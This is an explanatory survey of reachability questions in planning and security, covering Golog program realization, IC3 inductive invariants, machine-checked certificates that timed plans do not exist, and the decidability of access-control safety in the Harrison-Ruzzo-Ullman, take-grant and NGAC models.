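So far the robot could do any possible action at any time. In practice, an engineer often knows roughly what the robot should do and wants to leave only some decisions open. Golog is a programming language for this purpose, built on the situation calculus. A Golog program can contain actions, tests, sequences and loops, but also choices that the program does not settle, such as which of two branches to follow or which object to use. Hofmann and colleagues use ConGolog, a version in which parts of a program can also run concurrently. Their example is:

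```
( sBrew(Pot);
  (∃m WantStrong(m)) ≡ (c_brew(Pot) ≥ 2)?;
  eBrew(Pot);
  while ∃m ¬IsFull(m) do
      π m. sPour(Pot,m); ePour(Pot,m)
  done )
‖ wait()*
```

The question mark denotes a test, π m stands for a free choice of the object m, and the last line lets the robot wait any number of times while the rest of the program runs. The program doesn't specify how long each wait lasts. The test requires the brew to last at least two minutes if somebody wants strong coffee, and less than two minutes if nobody does. The robot passes a test in the same step as the next action, so the condition on the brewing time has to hold when the brew ends.

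A realization of a program is a sequence of actions that settles all the open choices and completes the program. Finding one is again a reachability problem. A configuration consists of a situation and the rest of the program still to be executed, and it is final if the program may stop there. The program has a realization if and only if a final configuration is reachable.

The algorithm for this problem is the same search as before, except that it stores each class of situations together with the remaining program. These programs can leave only finitely many different remainders, so the number of stored pairs is finite, and Hofmann and colleagues conclude that realization is decidable. For the example, they give the realization

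```
[sBrew(Pot); wait(2); eBrew(Pot); sPour(Pot,Mug1); ePour(Pot,Mug1);
 sPour(Pot,Mug2); ePour(Pot,Mug2)]
```

which satisfies every precondition. The search has chosen the two-minute wait and the order of the mugs.

This realization fills both mugs with strong coffee, although only the first should have it. Hofmann and colleagues therefore add a final test, ∀m (Strong(m) ≡ WantStrong(m)), and the extended program has no realization. The program brews only once, and it must brew for at least two minutes because one mug should be strong, so both mugs get strong coffee. The final test is φ2, which the robot can reach when no program restricts it, so the failure is due to the program rather than the robot's abilities.

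Each run of a program is an executable history of the same action theory, so a program can only remove possibilities. The answer to φ3 therefore holds for every Golog program for this robot, while an answer about one program may not hold for others. A search for a hazard during a program has to check every configuration it finds, not only the final ones, because the robot could pass through the hazard and still finish its work.

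### What the robot has to know and control

The method needs a fixed, finite set of objects, which also fixes the number of clocks. It therefore can't handle a café that gives each new order its own timer and sets no limit on the number of orders. It also assumes complete information about the initial situation, so the robot has to know whether the pot is full when it starts.

Hofmann and colleagues also assume that the agent controls everything, so the search chooses every action and the length of every wait. Suppose instead that the coffee machine ends the brew by itself after one to three minutes. Strong coffee is still reachable, but the robot cannot ensure that it gets any. Finding a strategy that works whatever the environment does is called reactive synthesis. *Reactive Synthesis for Golog Specifications in the Propositional Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues,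 2026) studies this problem for Golog programs. Hofmann and colleagues contrast such work with their own, which adds continuous time but has no adversary, and suggest combining the two in future research.

Waiting is always possible in a clocked theory, so nothing can force the robot to act before a deadline. If the hazard is coffee that has been brewing for more than five minutes, it is reachable, because the robot could leave the pot alone. An engineer who knows that the robot's controller always ends a brew in time has to include this in the query. A monitor can record whether any brew has ended late, and the engineer can then restrict the query to hazards in histories where every brew, including any still in progress, has stayed within the limit.

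The clocks are also perfectly accurate, which matters when an answer has no margin. If φ3 allowed two minutes instead of one, it would be reachable, but only by starting the brew immediately and stopping it at exactly two minutes, which no physical robot can do reliably. A "no" can be just as fragile. In theory, strong coffee can't be made in less than two minutes, but a brewing clock that runs one per cent fast would reach 2 after about 1.98 minutes. The answer to φ3 itself is much more robust, because the brewing clock would have to run at twice the correct speed to make it wrong.

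## Proving that no timed plan exists

A small program can check a plan by replaying it in the model, but a claim that no plan exists gives it nothing to replay. Under the rules of the 2016 planning competition for unsolvable problems, a planner that wrongly reported a problem as unsolvable was disqualified from that problem's whole family. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) says this rule was meant to discourage guessing. Outside a competition, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so such a rule can't be enforced. *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018) says users had no choice but to "trust the planner blindly".

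### An invariant for an airlock

The usual evidence that a target is unreachable is an inductive invariant, which here means a set of states that meets three conditions:

1. It contains the initial state.
2. No action leads from a state in the set to a state outside it.
3. It contains no target state.

An inductive invariant exists exactly when the target is unreachable. If one exists, a history that reached the target would start inside the set and end outside it, so one of its actions would have to leave the set, which condition 2 forbids. Conversely, if the target is unreachable, the set of all reachable states meets the three conditions.

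Suppose the laboratory gets an airlock with an inner and an outer door. Three facts describe it. Inner means that the inner door is open, Outer means that the outer door is open, and Key means that the key is in the outer door's lock. All three are false at the start, and the hazard is that both doors are open.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| open inner | not Inner, not Outer, not Key | Inner | |
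| close inner | Inner | | Inner |
| open outer | Key, not Outer | Outer | |
| close outer | Outer | | Outer |
| insert key | not Inner, not Key | Key | |
| remove key | Key, not Outer | | Key |

The obvious candidate is the set of all states without the hazard, ¬(Inner ∧ Outer). It meets conditions 1 and 3 but not condition 2. The state {Inner, Key} belongs to it, and opening the outer door in that state leads to the hazard. The robot can never get into {Inner, Key}, but the candidate does not exclude it. A stronger formula does:

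¬(Inner ∧ Outer) ∧ ¬(Inner ∧ Key).

Closing a door or removing the key only makes a fact false, so neither action can violate this formula. Opening the inner door requires the outer door to be closed and the key to be out. Inserting the key requires the inner door to be closed. Opening the outer door requires the key to be in, and the formula guarantees that the inner door is closed whenever the key is in. The formula is therefore an inductive invariant, and the airlock is safe.

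Five states satisfy the formula, but the robot can reach only four of them. The fifth has the outer door open with no key in it. Including this state does no harm, and a formula that may include some unreachable states can be much shorter than an exact description of the reachable ones.

### How IC3 finds the missing condition

The IC3 algorithm, also known as property-directed reachability (PDR), searches for such strengthenings automatically. Aaron Bradley developed it around 2010 for checking hardware. IC3 stands for "Incremental Construction of Inductive Clauses for Indubitable Correctness" (Blankestijn and Laarman, 2023, *Incremental Property Directed Reachability*).

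IC3 maintains a sequence of sets F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ. F₀ contains only the initial state. Each set contains the one before it, every action from a state in Fᵢ leads into Fᵢ₊₁, and none of the sets contains a hazardous state. Fᵢ therefore contains every state within i actions of the start, and usually some others. On the airlock, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. No single action leads from the initial state to the hazard, so IC3 starts F₁ as the set of all states without the hazard. It then has a SAT solver look for a state in F₁ from which one action leads to the hazard. The solver finds {Inner, Key}.
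2. IC3 checks whether one action can lead from F₀ to {Inner, Key}. None can, because the robot would have to open the inner door and insert the key, so IC3 may remove this state from F₁.
3. Before doing so, IC3 tries to remove similar states too. No action from F₀ leads to any state with both Inner and Key true, whatever the outer door is doing. IC3 therefore adds the condition ¬(Inner ∧ Key) to F₁. It cannot exclude all states with Inner or all states with Key, because the robot can reach one of each in a single action.
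4. No state in F₁ now leads to the hazard, so IC3 starts F₂, again with all states that lack the hazard. It checks whether ¬(Inner ∧ Key) still holds after every action from F₁. It does, so IC3 adds the condition to F₂ as well.

F₁ and F₂ are now equal. Since every action from F₁ leads into F₂, no action leads out of F₁, and IC3 has found the invariant. If it had traced the hazard back to the initial state, the trace would have been a counterexample. Later versions, including the one in *Property Directed Reachability with Extended Resolution* (2025), use the same test for stopping.

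Each query to the SAT solver concerns a single action, whereas bounded search needs a copy of every fact for each point in time. IC3 can also find an invariant before it has searched as far as the farthest reachable state. In the airlock, that state has the key in and the outer door open, and it is two actions from the start. F₁ already includes it, although F₁ only has to contain the states within one action. Goldberg (2018), in *Improving Convergence Rate Of IC3*, notes that the algorithm usually needs far fewer sets than the number of actions to the farthest reachable state. This is not guaranteed, and in the worst case IC3 needs as many sets as there are states without the hazard. Goldberg proposes a variant that never needs more sets than the number of actions to the farthest reachable state.

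A changed design needs a new proof, but the proof doesn't always have to start from scratch. Blankestijn and Laarman reuse the conditions learned on one version of a system when they check the next. On a puzzle about computing with limited memory, this made the checks about 50% faster when each version allowed less memory than the last, but gave no further improvement when each version allowed more.

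*Property Directed Reachability for Automated Planning* (Suda, 2014) was the first study of the algorithm as a planner. Suda reversed the algorithm's direction, so the sets surround the goal instead of the initial state. The set with index i contains every state from which the goal is at most i actions away, and perhaps others. A state outside the set is therefore more than i actions from the goal, which lets the sets guide a search forward from the initial state. If two neighbouring sets become equal and exclude the initial state, no plan exists, and Suda calls the final set a certificate of non-reachability. The states outside it form an inductive invariant in the usual forward direction.

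Suda also replaced the SAT solver with a procedure that answers each one-action query in polynomial time. This version was faster than the standard algorithm, and Suda found it highly competitive with the best planners of the time. It solved most problems in several families. One of the algorithm's original ideas, a more elaborate way of generalizing in step 3, seemed to be of limited use for planning.

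### Certificates that another program can check

A planner that finds an invariant can output it for another program to check. Eriksson and colleagues worked out what form the invariant should take. Their checker tests the initial state and the goal. Then, for each action, it combines the invariant's formula with the action's preconditions and effects, and tests whether the formula must also hold after the action.

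No fast method is known for these tests on arbitrary formulas. They take polynomial time for binary decision diagrams, for formulas whose clauses contain at most two facts, and for Horn formulas, whose clauses contain at most one unnegated fact. The airlock's invariant is equivalent to (¬Inner ∨ ¬Outer) ∧ (¬Inner ∨ ¬Key), so it fits both of the last two forms.

A planner that searches state by state explores some states and discards others because an estimate shows that the goal can't be reached from them. It does not produce one formula for the whole set, so Eriksson and colleagues let it submit a collection of sets: one for each explored state and an inductive invariant for each discarded state. The checker confirms that every action from an explored state leads into some set in the collection.

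They added certificates to the planner Fast Downward and tested it on 702 unsolvable tasks with two estimates. The h^max estimate ignores what actions delete, and merge-and-shrink measures distances in a smaller, abstract version of the task. The planner had 30 minutes per task and the checker four hours, each with 2 GiB of memory.

| Estimate | Proved unsolvable without certificates | With certificates | Certificate verified |
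|---|---|---|---|
| h^max | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

Every verification that failed ran out of time or memory. When the planner had to produce certificates, it solved a third fewer tasks with h^max and a seventh fewer with merge-and-shrink. These were first prototypes. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) later extended the idea to the cost of plans. Its certificates treat the cost so far as part of the state and prove that no plan is cheaper than a given bound. If a plan costs exactly that much, the certificate proves it optimal.

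Checking a certificate takes polynomial time in its size, but the certificate can be exponentially larger than the planning task. If every unsolvable task had a certificate of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time, unsolvability would be in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers all have such certificates. Planning is PSPACE-complete, and so is unsolvability, because an algorithm that decides whether a plan exists also decides whether none does. Short certificates for every unsolvable task would therefore make NP equal to PSPACE, which few computer scientists expect.

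Plans can also be exponentially long in the worst case, as the shortest plan for the Tower of Hanoi is. In practice, "yes" is often easier to prove than "no", because most plans that people want are short, while the number of reachable states is often enormous even in simple tasks. A certificate for "no" is short only if a compact formula describes a suitable set of states and the planner finds that formula.

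### Three fuses and one match

It is harder to get a planner to produce a certificate that no plan exists when the problem involves time. In *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, David Wang and Mohammad Abdulaziz point out that planners for timed problems would need substantial changes to produce succinct certificates. They instead translate the problem into timed automata, for which a practical method of producing and checking certificates already exists.

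In their running example, someone has to mend fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches. The person has one free hand and can mend only one fuse at a time, and a match must burn throughout each repair. In the unsolvable version, there are three fuses that take two seconds each to mend, but the only match burns for exactly five seconds, one second less than the repairs need.

The model also forbids two events from happening at the same instant if one changes something that the other needs. Finishing a repair frees the hand, and starting the next one requires a free hand, so some time must pass in between, however little. Three repairs therefore take slightly more than six seconds, and even a match that burned for exactly six seconds would not last long enough.

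The translation gives each action its own timed automaton with four locations: inactive, starting, running and ending. No time can pass in "starting" or "ending". The example has one action for lighting the match and three for mending fuses. Each action has two clocks, one for the time since it last started and one for the time since it last ended. A repair can end only when its first clock is at 2, and the match goes out when its first clock is at 5. Wang and Abdulaziz count 27 clock constraints that only stop the hand from doing two repairs at once or moving from one to another without any time passing.

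Each fact becomes a variable with the value 0 or 1, and a second variable counts the running actions that need the fact to stay true. Each repair adds 1 to the count for the light when it starts and subtracts 1 when it ends. The match can go out only when this count is zero, so it cannot go out during a repair. A fifth automaton sets the initial values and moves to a goal location if all three fuses are mended and no action is running.

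Whether a plan exists now depends on whether the network of automata can reach the goal location. The model checker TChecker explores the network, grouping clock values into zones. If it never finds the goal location, it outputs the explored states as a certificate. The certificate is again an inductive invariant, and a separate program checks that it contains the start, that no step leads out of it, and that it excludes the goal location.

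### Why one direction is enough

The conclusion depends on a theorem that if the planning problem has a valid plan, the network produced by the translation can reach its goal location. Therefore, if the network cannot reach that location, no valid plan exists.

To prove the theorem, Wang and Abdulaziz take an arbitrary plan and construct a run of the network that imitates it. The difficult part is ordering the steps that happen at the same instant. Ending actions must first release the facts they needed, then the effects of all starting and ending actions take place, and then the starting actions can claim the facts they need. In any other order, the network could get stuck on a valid plan. They also prove that every variable stays within its limits throughout the run. They say that earlier informal proofs left gaps on both points.

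The converse of the theorem does not hold in general, but it is not needed. If an action requires a numeric condition throughout its duration, the network checks the condition only when the action starts and ends, so it can carry out some invalid plans. Because of this over-approximation, the network may reach the goal location when no plan exists, and the system then cannot certify that the problem is unsolvable. The system still never certifies a solvable problem as unsolvable.

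The original system handled only true-or-false facts. A later revision added whole numbers, which need upper and lower limits because planning with unlimited numbers is undecidable. The system estimates these limits before the search by starting from the initial values, applying the actions to ranges of numbers, and enlarging the ranges until they stop growing. For example, if there are three spare fuses and each repair requires at least one and uses one up, the range settles at 0 to 3. A count of the matches lit so far has no such condition, so its estimated range becomes infinite even though each match can burn only once, and the system returns no answer for such problems.

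### What has to be trusted

Wang and Abdulaziz verified the translation and its implementation in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant whose small core checks every step of a proof. The certificate checker, by Simon Wimmer and Joshua von Mutius, was already verified in the same system. Other parts of the process have no such proof:

| Part | Must users trust it? |
|---|---|
| parser, which reads the problem | yes |
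| grounder, which turns action templates into concrete actions | yes |
| translation into timed automata | no, verified |
| TChecker, which explores the automata | no, another program checks its certificate |
| certificate checker | no, verified |
| Isabelle's core and its code generator | yes |
| compiler, runtime and hardware | yes |

TChecker can be fast and complicated because its errors cannot lead to a false proof. If it misses a state, its certificate is not closed under the network's steps, and the checker rejects the certificate. A bug can still leave the user without an answer, for example if TChecker crashes. Verifying the whole model checker would prevent this, but Wang and Abdulaziz think it is most likely infeasible to verify one that performs as well as the best unverified tools.

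An error in the grounder is more dangerous. If the grounder leaves out an action, the system can certify a solvable problem as unsolvable even if every later stage works correctly, because the certificate applies to a problem with fewer actions. Wang and Abdulaziz plan to verify the grounder too.

### Results on 397 unsolvable problems

The evaluation used five families of unsolvable timed problems. Each run had 30 minutes and 48 GiB of memory. The other tools were the planners TAMER and OPTIC, and the model checkers nuXmv and UPPAAL, which ran on translations produced by TAMER. The table shows how many problems each tool proved unsolvable, using the better of two TAMER algorithms:

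| Family | Problems | Wang and Abdulaziz | TAMER | OPTIC | nuXmv | UPPAAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches and fuses | 9 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| jobs with start and end windows | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| treating items in a fixed order | 12 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| pallet robots, more battery | 128 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 22 | 1 |
| pallet robots, less battery | 240 | 68 | 88 | 100 | 112 | 54 |
| total | 397 | 75 | 112 | 106 | 146 | 66 |

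Only the 75 results of Wang and Abdulaziz's system come with a certificate that a verified program has checked. The system ran out of time in 176 of the other 322 cases and out of memory in 135. In the remaining 11, TChecker could not determine limits for the clocks.

The verified system performed about as well as UPPAAL overall, but nuXmv proved almost twice as many problems unsolvable. Most of the difference comes from problems with pallet robots whose batteries are too weak for the job. OPTIC ruled out 101 of these problems before searching, because it found that no robot could move. nuXmv looks for an inductive invariant over the numbers without exploring the states, which works well for battery levels and distances. TChecker has to explore the many combinations of actions that could run at the same time.

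The matches-and-fuses problem is hard for every tool, though a person can settle it by counting. One match is enough to repair two fuses, so m matches are too few for f fuses if 2m < f. nuXmv has difficulty finding this condition, and none of the tools detects that the fuses are interchangeable, so they search through the same repairs in many different orders.

Running times rise steeply within a family of problems. The system certified the example with three fuses in 0.29 seconds, producing a certificate of less than a megabyte. The next problem took 0.55 seconds, but the one after that took 427 seconds and had a certificate of 835 megabytes. Almost all the time goes into exploring the automata and reading and checking the certificate, while the verified translation takes very little. A coarser way of grouping clock values would reduce the 427 seconds to about 92 and the certificate to 242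 megabytes, but the checker does not yet support such certificates.

### What a machine-checked proof adds

A theorem proved on paper can be wrong, and a program based on a correct theorem can still contain errors. Eriksson and colleagues mention several published but flawed methods for skipping redundant orders of actions in a search. Isabelle would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma in the 2024 version of Hofmann and colleagues' paper. Isabelle also generates the executable code from the verified definitions, so the theorem applies to the program as well as the method.

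This assurance takes 43,000 lines of Isabelle text, compared with 17,500 for an earlier verified planner without time. Claude models wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines that added support for numbers. Isabelle checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, but it cannot check whether the definitions match what people mean by a valid plan. About 800 of the 15,800 lines define what plans with numbers mean, and these need careful human review more than the proofs do.

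The theorem assumes that an action never overlaps with another run of itself, so the certificate does not rule out plans that break this rule. Planning is PSPACE-complete under this assumption. Without it, planning is EXPSPACE-complete if there is a fixed minimum gap between conflicting events, and undecidable if the gap can be arbitrarily short. The assumption is harmless for a match that burns only once, but it matters for problems that might have plans that start the same job twice in parallel.

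These checks also cannot establish that the model describes the real cellar. As with the laboratory door that can blow shut, the answer may be wrong if the model leaves something out. If the person has a torch that the model omits, for example, they could mend all three fuses despite the certificate.

Uncertain durations are easier to handle, because the system accepts a range for the length of an action. A certificate covers every duration in the range, so a wider range gives a stronger proof. If the match may burn for five to six seconds, three fuses are still too many. If the upper limit is seven seconds, a plan exists in the model, but it depends on choosing a match that burns long enough. The person in the cellar may not be able to do that.

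## Who can obtain which permission

On a shared computer, users can change what other users can do. If the owner of a file lets a colleague share it, the colleague may pass access on to people the owner doesn't know. Before granting a permission, the owner would like to know who could eventually obtain it, which is a reachability question. Users also create files and start programs, so the set of objects keeps changing, unlike in the cellar with its three fuses and one match.

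In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) formalized the question of who can obtain which permission and proved that no algorithm can answer it for every system.

### The access matrix

Their model represents only who has which rights on a computer. A subject is anything that can act, such as a user, a running program or an agent built on a language model. An object is anything a subject can have rights to, such as a file, and every subject is also an object. The access matrix has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and the cell in row s and column o contains the rights that s has to o. The kinds of right come from a fixed, finite list, but the matrix can gain and lose rows and columns.

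Subjects change the matrix through commands. A command can have conditions, each of which tests whether a certain right is present in a certain cell. If all the conditions hold, the system carries out a fixed sequence of primitive operations. There are six kinds: enter a right into a cell, delete a right from a cell, create a subject, create an object, destroy a subject and destroy an object. For example, this command creates a file f and makes x its owner:

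```
create_file(x, f):
    create object f
    enter own into (x, f)
```

In an action theory, each possible entry in the matrix is a fluent, a command with its parameters filled in is an action, and the command's conditions are the action's preconditions.

Harrison and colleagues argued that the model could express almost all the protection schemes proposed up to then, though some required a workaround. For example, no command can give every user the right to read a file, because a command has a fixed number of parameters and the number of users has no limit. To model Unix file permissions, they therefore treated each file as a subject and stored "anyone may read" as a right that the file has to itself.

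### A leak in two commands

Suppose Sam owns a file of salaries. While Sam is on leave, Joe should be able to give managers access to the file, but Joe isn't supposed to read it. The system has three rights (own, deputy and read) and three commands:

```
appoint(x, y, f):  if own in (x, f)     then enter deputy into (y, f)
share(x, y, f):    if deputy in (x, f)  then enter read into (y, f)
dismiss(x, y, f):  if own in (x, f)     then delete deputy from (y, f)
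```

The rights to the file can change as follows:

| Command | Sam's rights | Joe's rights |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | own | none |
| appoint(Sam, Joe, file) | own | deputy |
| share(Joe, Joe, file) | own | deputy, read |
| dismiss(Sam, Joe, file) | own | read |

Joe gets the right to read the file by using the second command, "share", to share it with himself. The command allows this because its condition only tests for a right and doesn't compare x with y. Dismissing Joe afterwards removes only his right to share, so he can still read the file.

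For Sam, the first two commands are a counterexample to the claim that the file is safe, and for Joe they are a plan to get at the salaries. Joe can't carry out the plan alone, because Sam has to run the first command.

Harrison and colleagues define a leak as a command that enters a right into a cell that did not contain it before. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can leak that right, whoever issues the commands. By this definition, almost every useful system is unsafe, because owners are supposed to be able to give rights away. They therefore recommend testing a planned grant hypothetically by entering the right into the matrix, deleting Sam and anyone else Sam trusts not to pass rights on, and then checking whether the right to read can leak. With Joe as deputy and Sam deleted, share(Joe, Joe, file) is still possible, so Sam should not appoint Joe.

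This system is easy to check because it cannot create new subjects or objects. Its two subjects, three objects and three rights give 18 yes-or-no facts, so we can use the layered search from the finite world to determine who can obtain which right.

### A tape made of subjects

To prove that planning is PSPACE-complete, Bylander encoded a Turing machine with a limited tape as a planning problem. Harrison and colleagues similarly used an access matrix to encode a Turing machine, but let the tape grow.

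Each subject stands for one cell of the tape. If a cell contains the symbol X, its subject has the right X to itself. The subject for the cell under the machine's head also has a right to itself that stands for the machine's internal state. Each subject owns the next one, which puts the cells in order, and the last has a special right called "end". If the tape reads WXYZ and the machine is on the second cell in state q, the matrix is:

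| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | W | own | | |
| s2 | | X, q | own | |
| s3 | | | Y | own |
| s4 | | | | Z, end |

Suppose the machine's program tells it to replace X by Y, move left and go into state p. The corresponding command looks for subjects s and s′ such that s owns s′ and s′ has the rights X and q to itself. It deletes X and q there, enters Y in their place and enters p into the cell (s, s). In the matrix above, s1 then has W and p, and s2 has Y. Moves to the right work the same way until the head leaves the last cell. For that case, there is a command that lengthens the tape. It applies to the last subject, s, if the head is there in state q and reads X. The command creates a new subject s′ and changes the matrix as follows, with B for the blank symbol:

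| Cell of the matrix | Rights before | Rights after |
|---|---|---|
| (s, s) | X, q, end | Y |
| (s, s′) | does not exist | own |
| (s′, s′) | does not exist | B, p, end |

The conference version, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's *On Protection in Operating Systems*, omits the right "own" here. Without that right, the head could never move back from the new cell, because the command for a left move requires it.

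The machine has at most one next move, so at most one command is possible at any time. The matrix therefore simulates the machine step by step, and the right that stands for the final state leaks exactly if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decides safety would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

Safety can be undecidable even when the set of commands is fixed. If the commands imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape, no algorithm can decide safety for every starting matrix. Designers therefore can't count on finding a special algorithm for each system they build. The UC Davis lecture outline *April 7, 2017 Outline* (2017) adds that the unsafe systems are recursively enumerable, so whether a right can leak is still semi-decidable.

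The unboundedness comes entirely from creating subjects. Every matrix in the proof is finite, but a command can always add another subject to represent a new tape cell. The conditions test only for the presence of rights. A similar restriction made reachability decidable for counters, but it doesn't here because each subject has its own place in a chain of ownership, while the tokens in a Petri net are interchangeable. The commands also keep the right "end" on the last subject, so they can detect the end of the tape without testing that no further subject exists.

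### Restrictions that make safety decidable

Harrison and colleagues compare their result with one about the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but a well-known test shows that many useful grammars are not. They hoped to find a similarly useful class of protection systems, and their own attempts failed. Several restrictions do make safety decidable, at a price:

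| Restriction | Deciding whether a right can leak | What the system can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| nothing new | PSPACE-complete | add users, programs or files |
| no new subjects | decidable, as a coverability problem | add users or start programs |
| one operation per command | NP-complete | create a file and assign its owner in one step |
| one condition per command, and no destruction of subjects or objects | decidable | require two rights at once |

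If no new subjects or objects can be created, the matrix has a fixed number of cells and safety is a planning problem in a finite world. Every real computer limits the number of objects, but Harrison and colleagues point out that this makes the safety question decidable but not easy. The question is PSPACE-complete, and later models have the same complexity. In *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues study organizations in which several administrators assign people to roles, each under different rules. Deciding whether some group of administrators can eventually give a user a certain role is also PSPACE-complete, and the paper derives some of its results from a connection with AI planning.

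If the system can create files but not subjects, files with identical columns are again interchangeable, because no command can distinguish them. A file's column lists the rights that each subject has to it, so two users and three rights give 2⁶ = 64 kinds of file. A Petri net can track how many files of each kind exist, using one place per kind. Creating a file adds a token, and changing someone's rights to a file moves its token to another place. A leak requires only that enough files of certain kinds are present, so checking for one is a coverability question. Answering it takes memory at most exponential in the size of the net, but the net grows exponentially with the number of subjects.

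**One operation per command.** A new subject starts with no rights, and no command can both create it and give it some. No condition can tell one new subject from another, so a single new subject can play the part of all of them. Harrison and colleagues conclude that the shortest sequence before a leak has at most

g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1

commands, where g is the number of rights, |S| the number of subjects and |O| the number of objects. For two subjects, three objects and three rights, this is 37. With a fixed set of commands, an algorithm can decide safety in time polynomial in the size of the matrix. If the commands are part of the input, the problem is NP-complete. To prove this, Harrison and colleagues use a single command that releases a right if its k parameters are all connected to each other in the matrix, so a leak exists exactly if the matrix contains a group of k such subjects.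 Finding such a group is a standard NP-complete problem.

Each command in Sam and Joe's system has only one operation, but most useful systems need commands with more. If creating a file and becoming its owner are separate commands, the second can't be limited to new files, because no condition can test that a file has no owner. Anyone could then use it to take over any file. Harrison and colleagues call the class of one-operation systems much too restricted to model interesting systems.

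The UC Davis outline lists safety as decidable if each command has one condition and the system never destroys a subject or object. If commands can have two conditions, safety is undecidable even when the system can't delete or destroy anything. But one condition is too few for a rule such as "the owner of a file may share it with members of the owner's team", which has to check both ownership and membership.

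A further possibility is to limit how many facts can hold at one time, which leaves the supply of new objects unlimited.

### Take and grant

In 1976, Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder published an algorithm that decides a similar question in linear time, even though users can create as many objects as they like. They achieved this by fixing the commands. In the take-grant model, a graph shows who has which rights to what, and only four rules can change it:

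- **take:** if a has the take right to b, and b has some right to c, then a can acquire that right to c.
- **grant:** if a has the grant right to b, and a has some right to c, then a can give that right to b.
- **create:** a subject can create a new subject or object and have any rights to it.
- **remove:** a subject can give up rights it has.

The safety question is whether a given subject can ever acquire a given right to a given object.

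Suppose Sam can read a file and has the take right to Joe. Sam can acquire Joe's rights, but it looks as if Joe can't acquire Sam's. With Sam's help, Joe can:

1. Joe creates a mailbox, with the take and grant rights to it.
2. Sam takes the grant right to the mailbox from Joe.
3. Sam grants the mailbox the right to read the file.
4. Joe takes the right to read the file from the mailbox.

A similar sequence reverses a grant right, so the direction of the connection between two subjects does not matter. A group of subjects connected by take and grant rights is called an island, and every member can obtain any right that another member has.

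Islands can also be connected through objects that can't act. Such a path is called a bridge, and it works only if the rights along it point in the correct directions. If Sam can grant rights to a mailbox and Joe can take them from it, Sam can pass rights to Joe. If both can only grant rights to the mailbox, nobody can get them out. The algorithm finds the islands and bridges and checks whether they connect the subject to someone who can supply the right. Creating objects doesn't complicate this check because a new object is connected only to its creator, so it never joins two users who had no connection before.

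The model can be checked quickly because it leaves the designer little to decide. Anyone with the take right to Joe can take every right that Joe has, and no rule can exempt the salaries. The model also can't express Joe's intended job, because only someone who has a right can grant it, and a deputy who can't read the file couldn't let anyone else read it. The answer depends on everyone on the path cooperating, as Sam did above. Later work on the model addressed whether someone can steal a right from owners who won't pass it on.

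Slower algorithms exist for richer schemes. In the scheme that Graham and Denning proposed in 1972, for example, owners control access to their objects, and safety is decidable in cubic time.

### What "before" means

*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) identified two errors in the original paper, published thirty years earlier. Several popular textbooks had reproduced one of them.

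That error is in the proof for commands with one operation. Harrison and colleagues left deletions out of the shortest leaky sequence because no condition tests for the absence of a right, so a deletion never makes another command possible. Tripunitara and Li give a counterexample with one subject, s, which has the right r over itself. One command enters r into that cell of the access matrix, and the other deletes it. At the start, entering r is not a leak, because the cell already contains it. But if r is deleted first, entering it again is a leak by the 1976 definition, and that leak depends on the deletion. The problem is still NP-complete, but the corrected proof needs five cases and gives a larger bound on the length of the sequence. For two subjects, three objects and three rights, the bound rises from 37 commands to 76.

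The second error concerns whether a right can leak to one particular object. Harrison and colleagues tried to reduce this question to the general one by marking the object with a special right and adding a command that reacts to the mark. Tripunitara and Li found five flaws in this construction. For example, if a program destroys and re-creates a configuration file, the new file lacks the mark, so the method can miss a leak. They also point out that a reduction in this direction can't show whether the particular question is decidable, because the general question is undecidable. Their own construction answers the general question by asking the particular one about every existing object and one that doesn't exist yet. An algorithm for the particular question would therefore also decide the general one, so the particular question is undecidable too.

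They also fix a small gap in the undecidability proof. If the Turing machine starts in its final state, it has already halted, but no command enters the corresponding right, so the right does not leak. Checking for this case first solves the problem.

These errors made Tripunitara and Li doubt the definition. A leak enters a right where it did not exist "before", which Harrison and colleagues formally define as immediately before the operation. Tripunitara and Li propose "simple safety", in which "before" means in the starting matrix. If a subject loses a right it had at the start and later regains it, this is then not a leak. They think this is most likely what Harrison and colleagues had in mind, partly because the faulty proof about deletions is correct under this definition, and later researchers had used it without noticing the difference. Simple safety is also undecidable, by the same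 proof as for the original definition.

Simple safety fits the definition of reachability better, because its hazard is a condition on a single matrix. The 1976 definition also counts rights that exist only in the middle of a command. Harrison and colleagues included these on purpose. They model reading a file as entering the read right and immediately deleting it, because a real program would copy the data in between. Their conference version compares such a command to a "neat burglar" who leaves no trace. Tripunitara and Li object that, under this definition, a user could exercise a right from a command that fails halfway, and they know of no real system that works this way. Temporary access is still a reasonable worry, since reading the salaries once is enough to learn them. An engineer who adopts simple safety can cover this case with a monitor, a "has read" right that the reading command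 enters and never deletes.

### Safety in a current standard

*Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) examines Next Generation Access Control, a standard published by the American National Standards Institute that represents permissions as a graph. A user has attributes, such as "teacher", and a resource has attributes, such as "exam paper". An edge between the two attributes may carry the right "read". A user can read a resource if a path leads from the user to the resource through such an edge. A system is safe if no sequence of commands gives any user a new kind of access to any resource.

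Tan and colleagues assume that each command has one operation and that everything the system could create comes from a finite list. Conditions can require that something is absent, which the 1976 model doesn't allow. Under these assumptions, deciding whether a system is safe is coNP-complete, so deciding whether it is unsafe is NP-complete.

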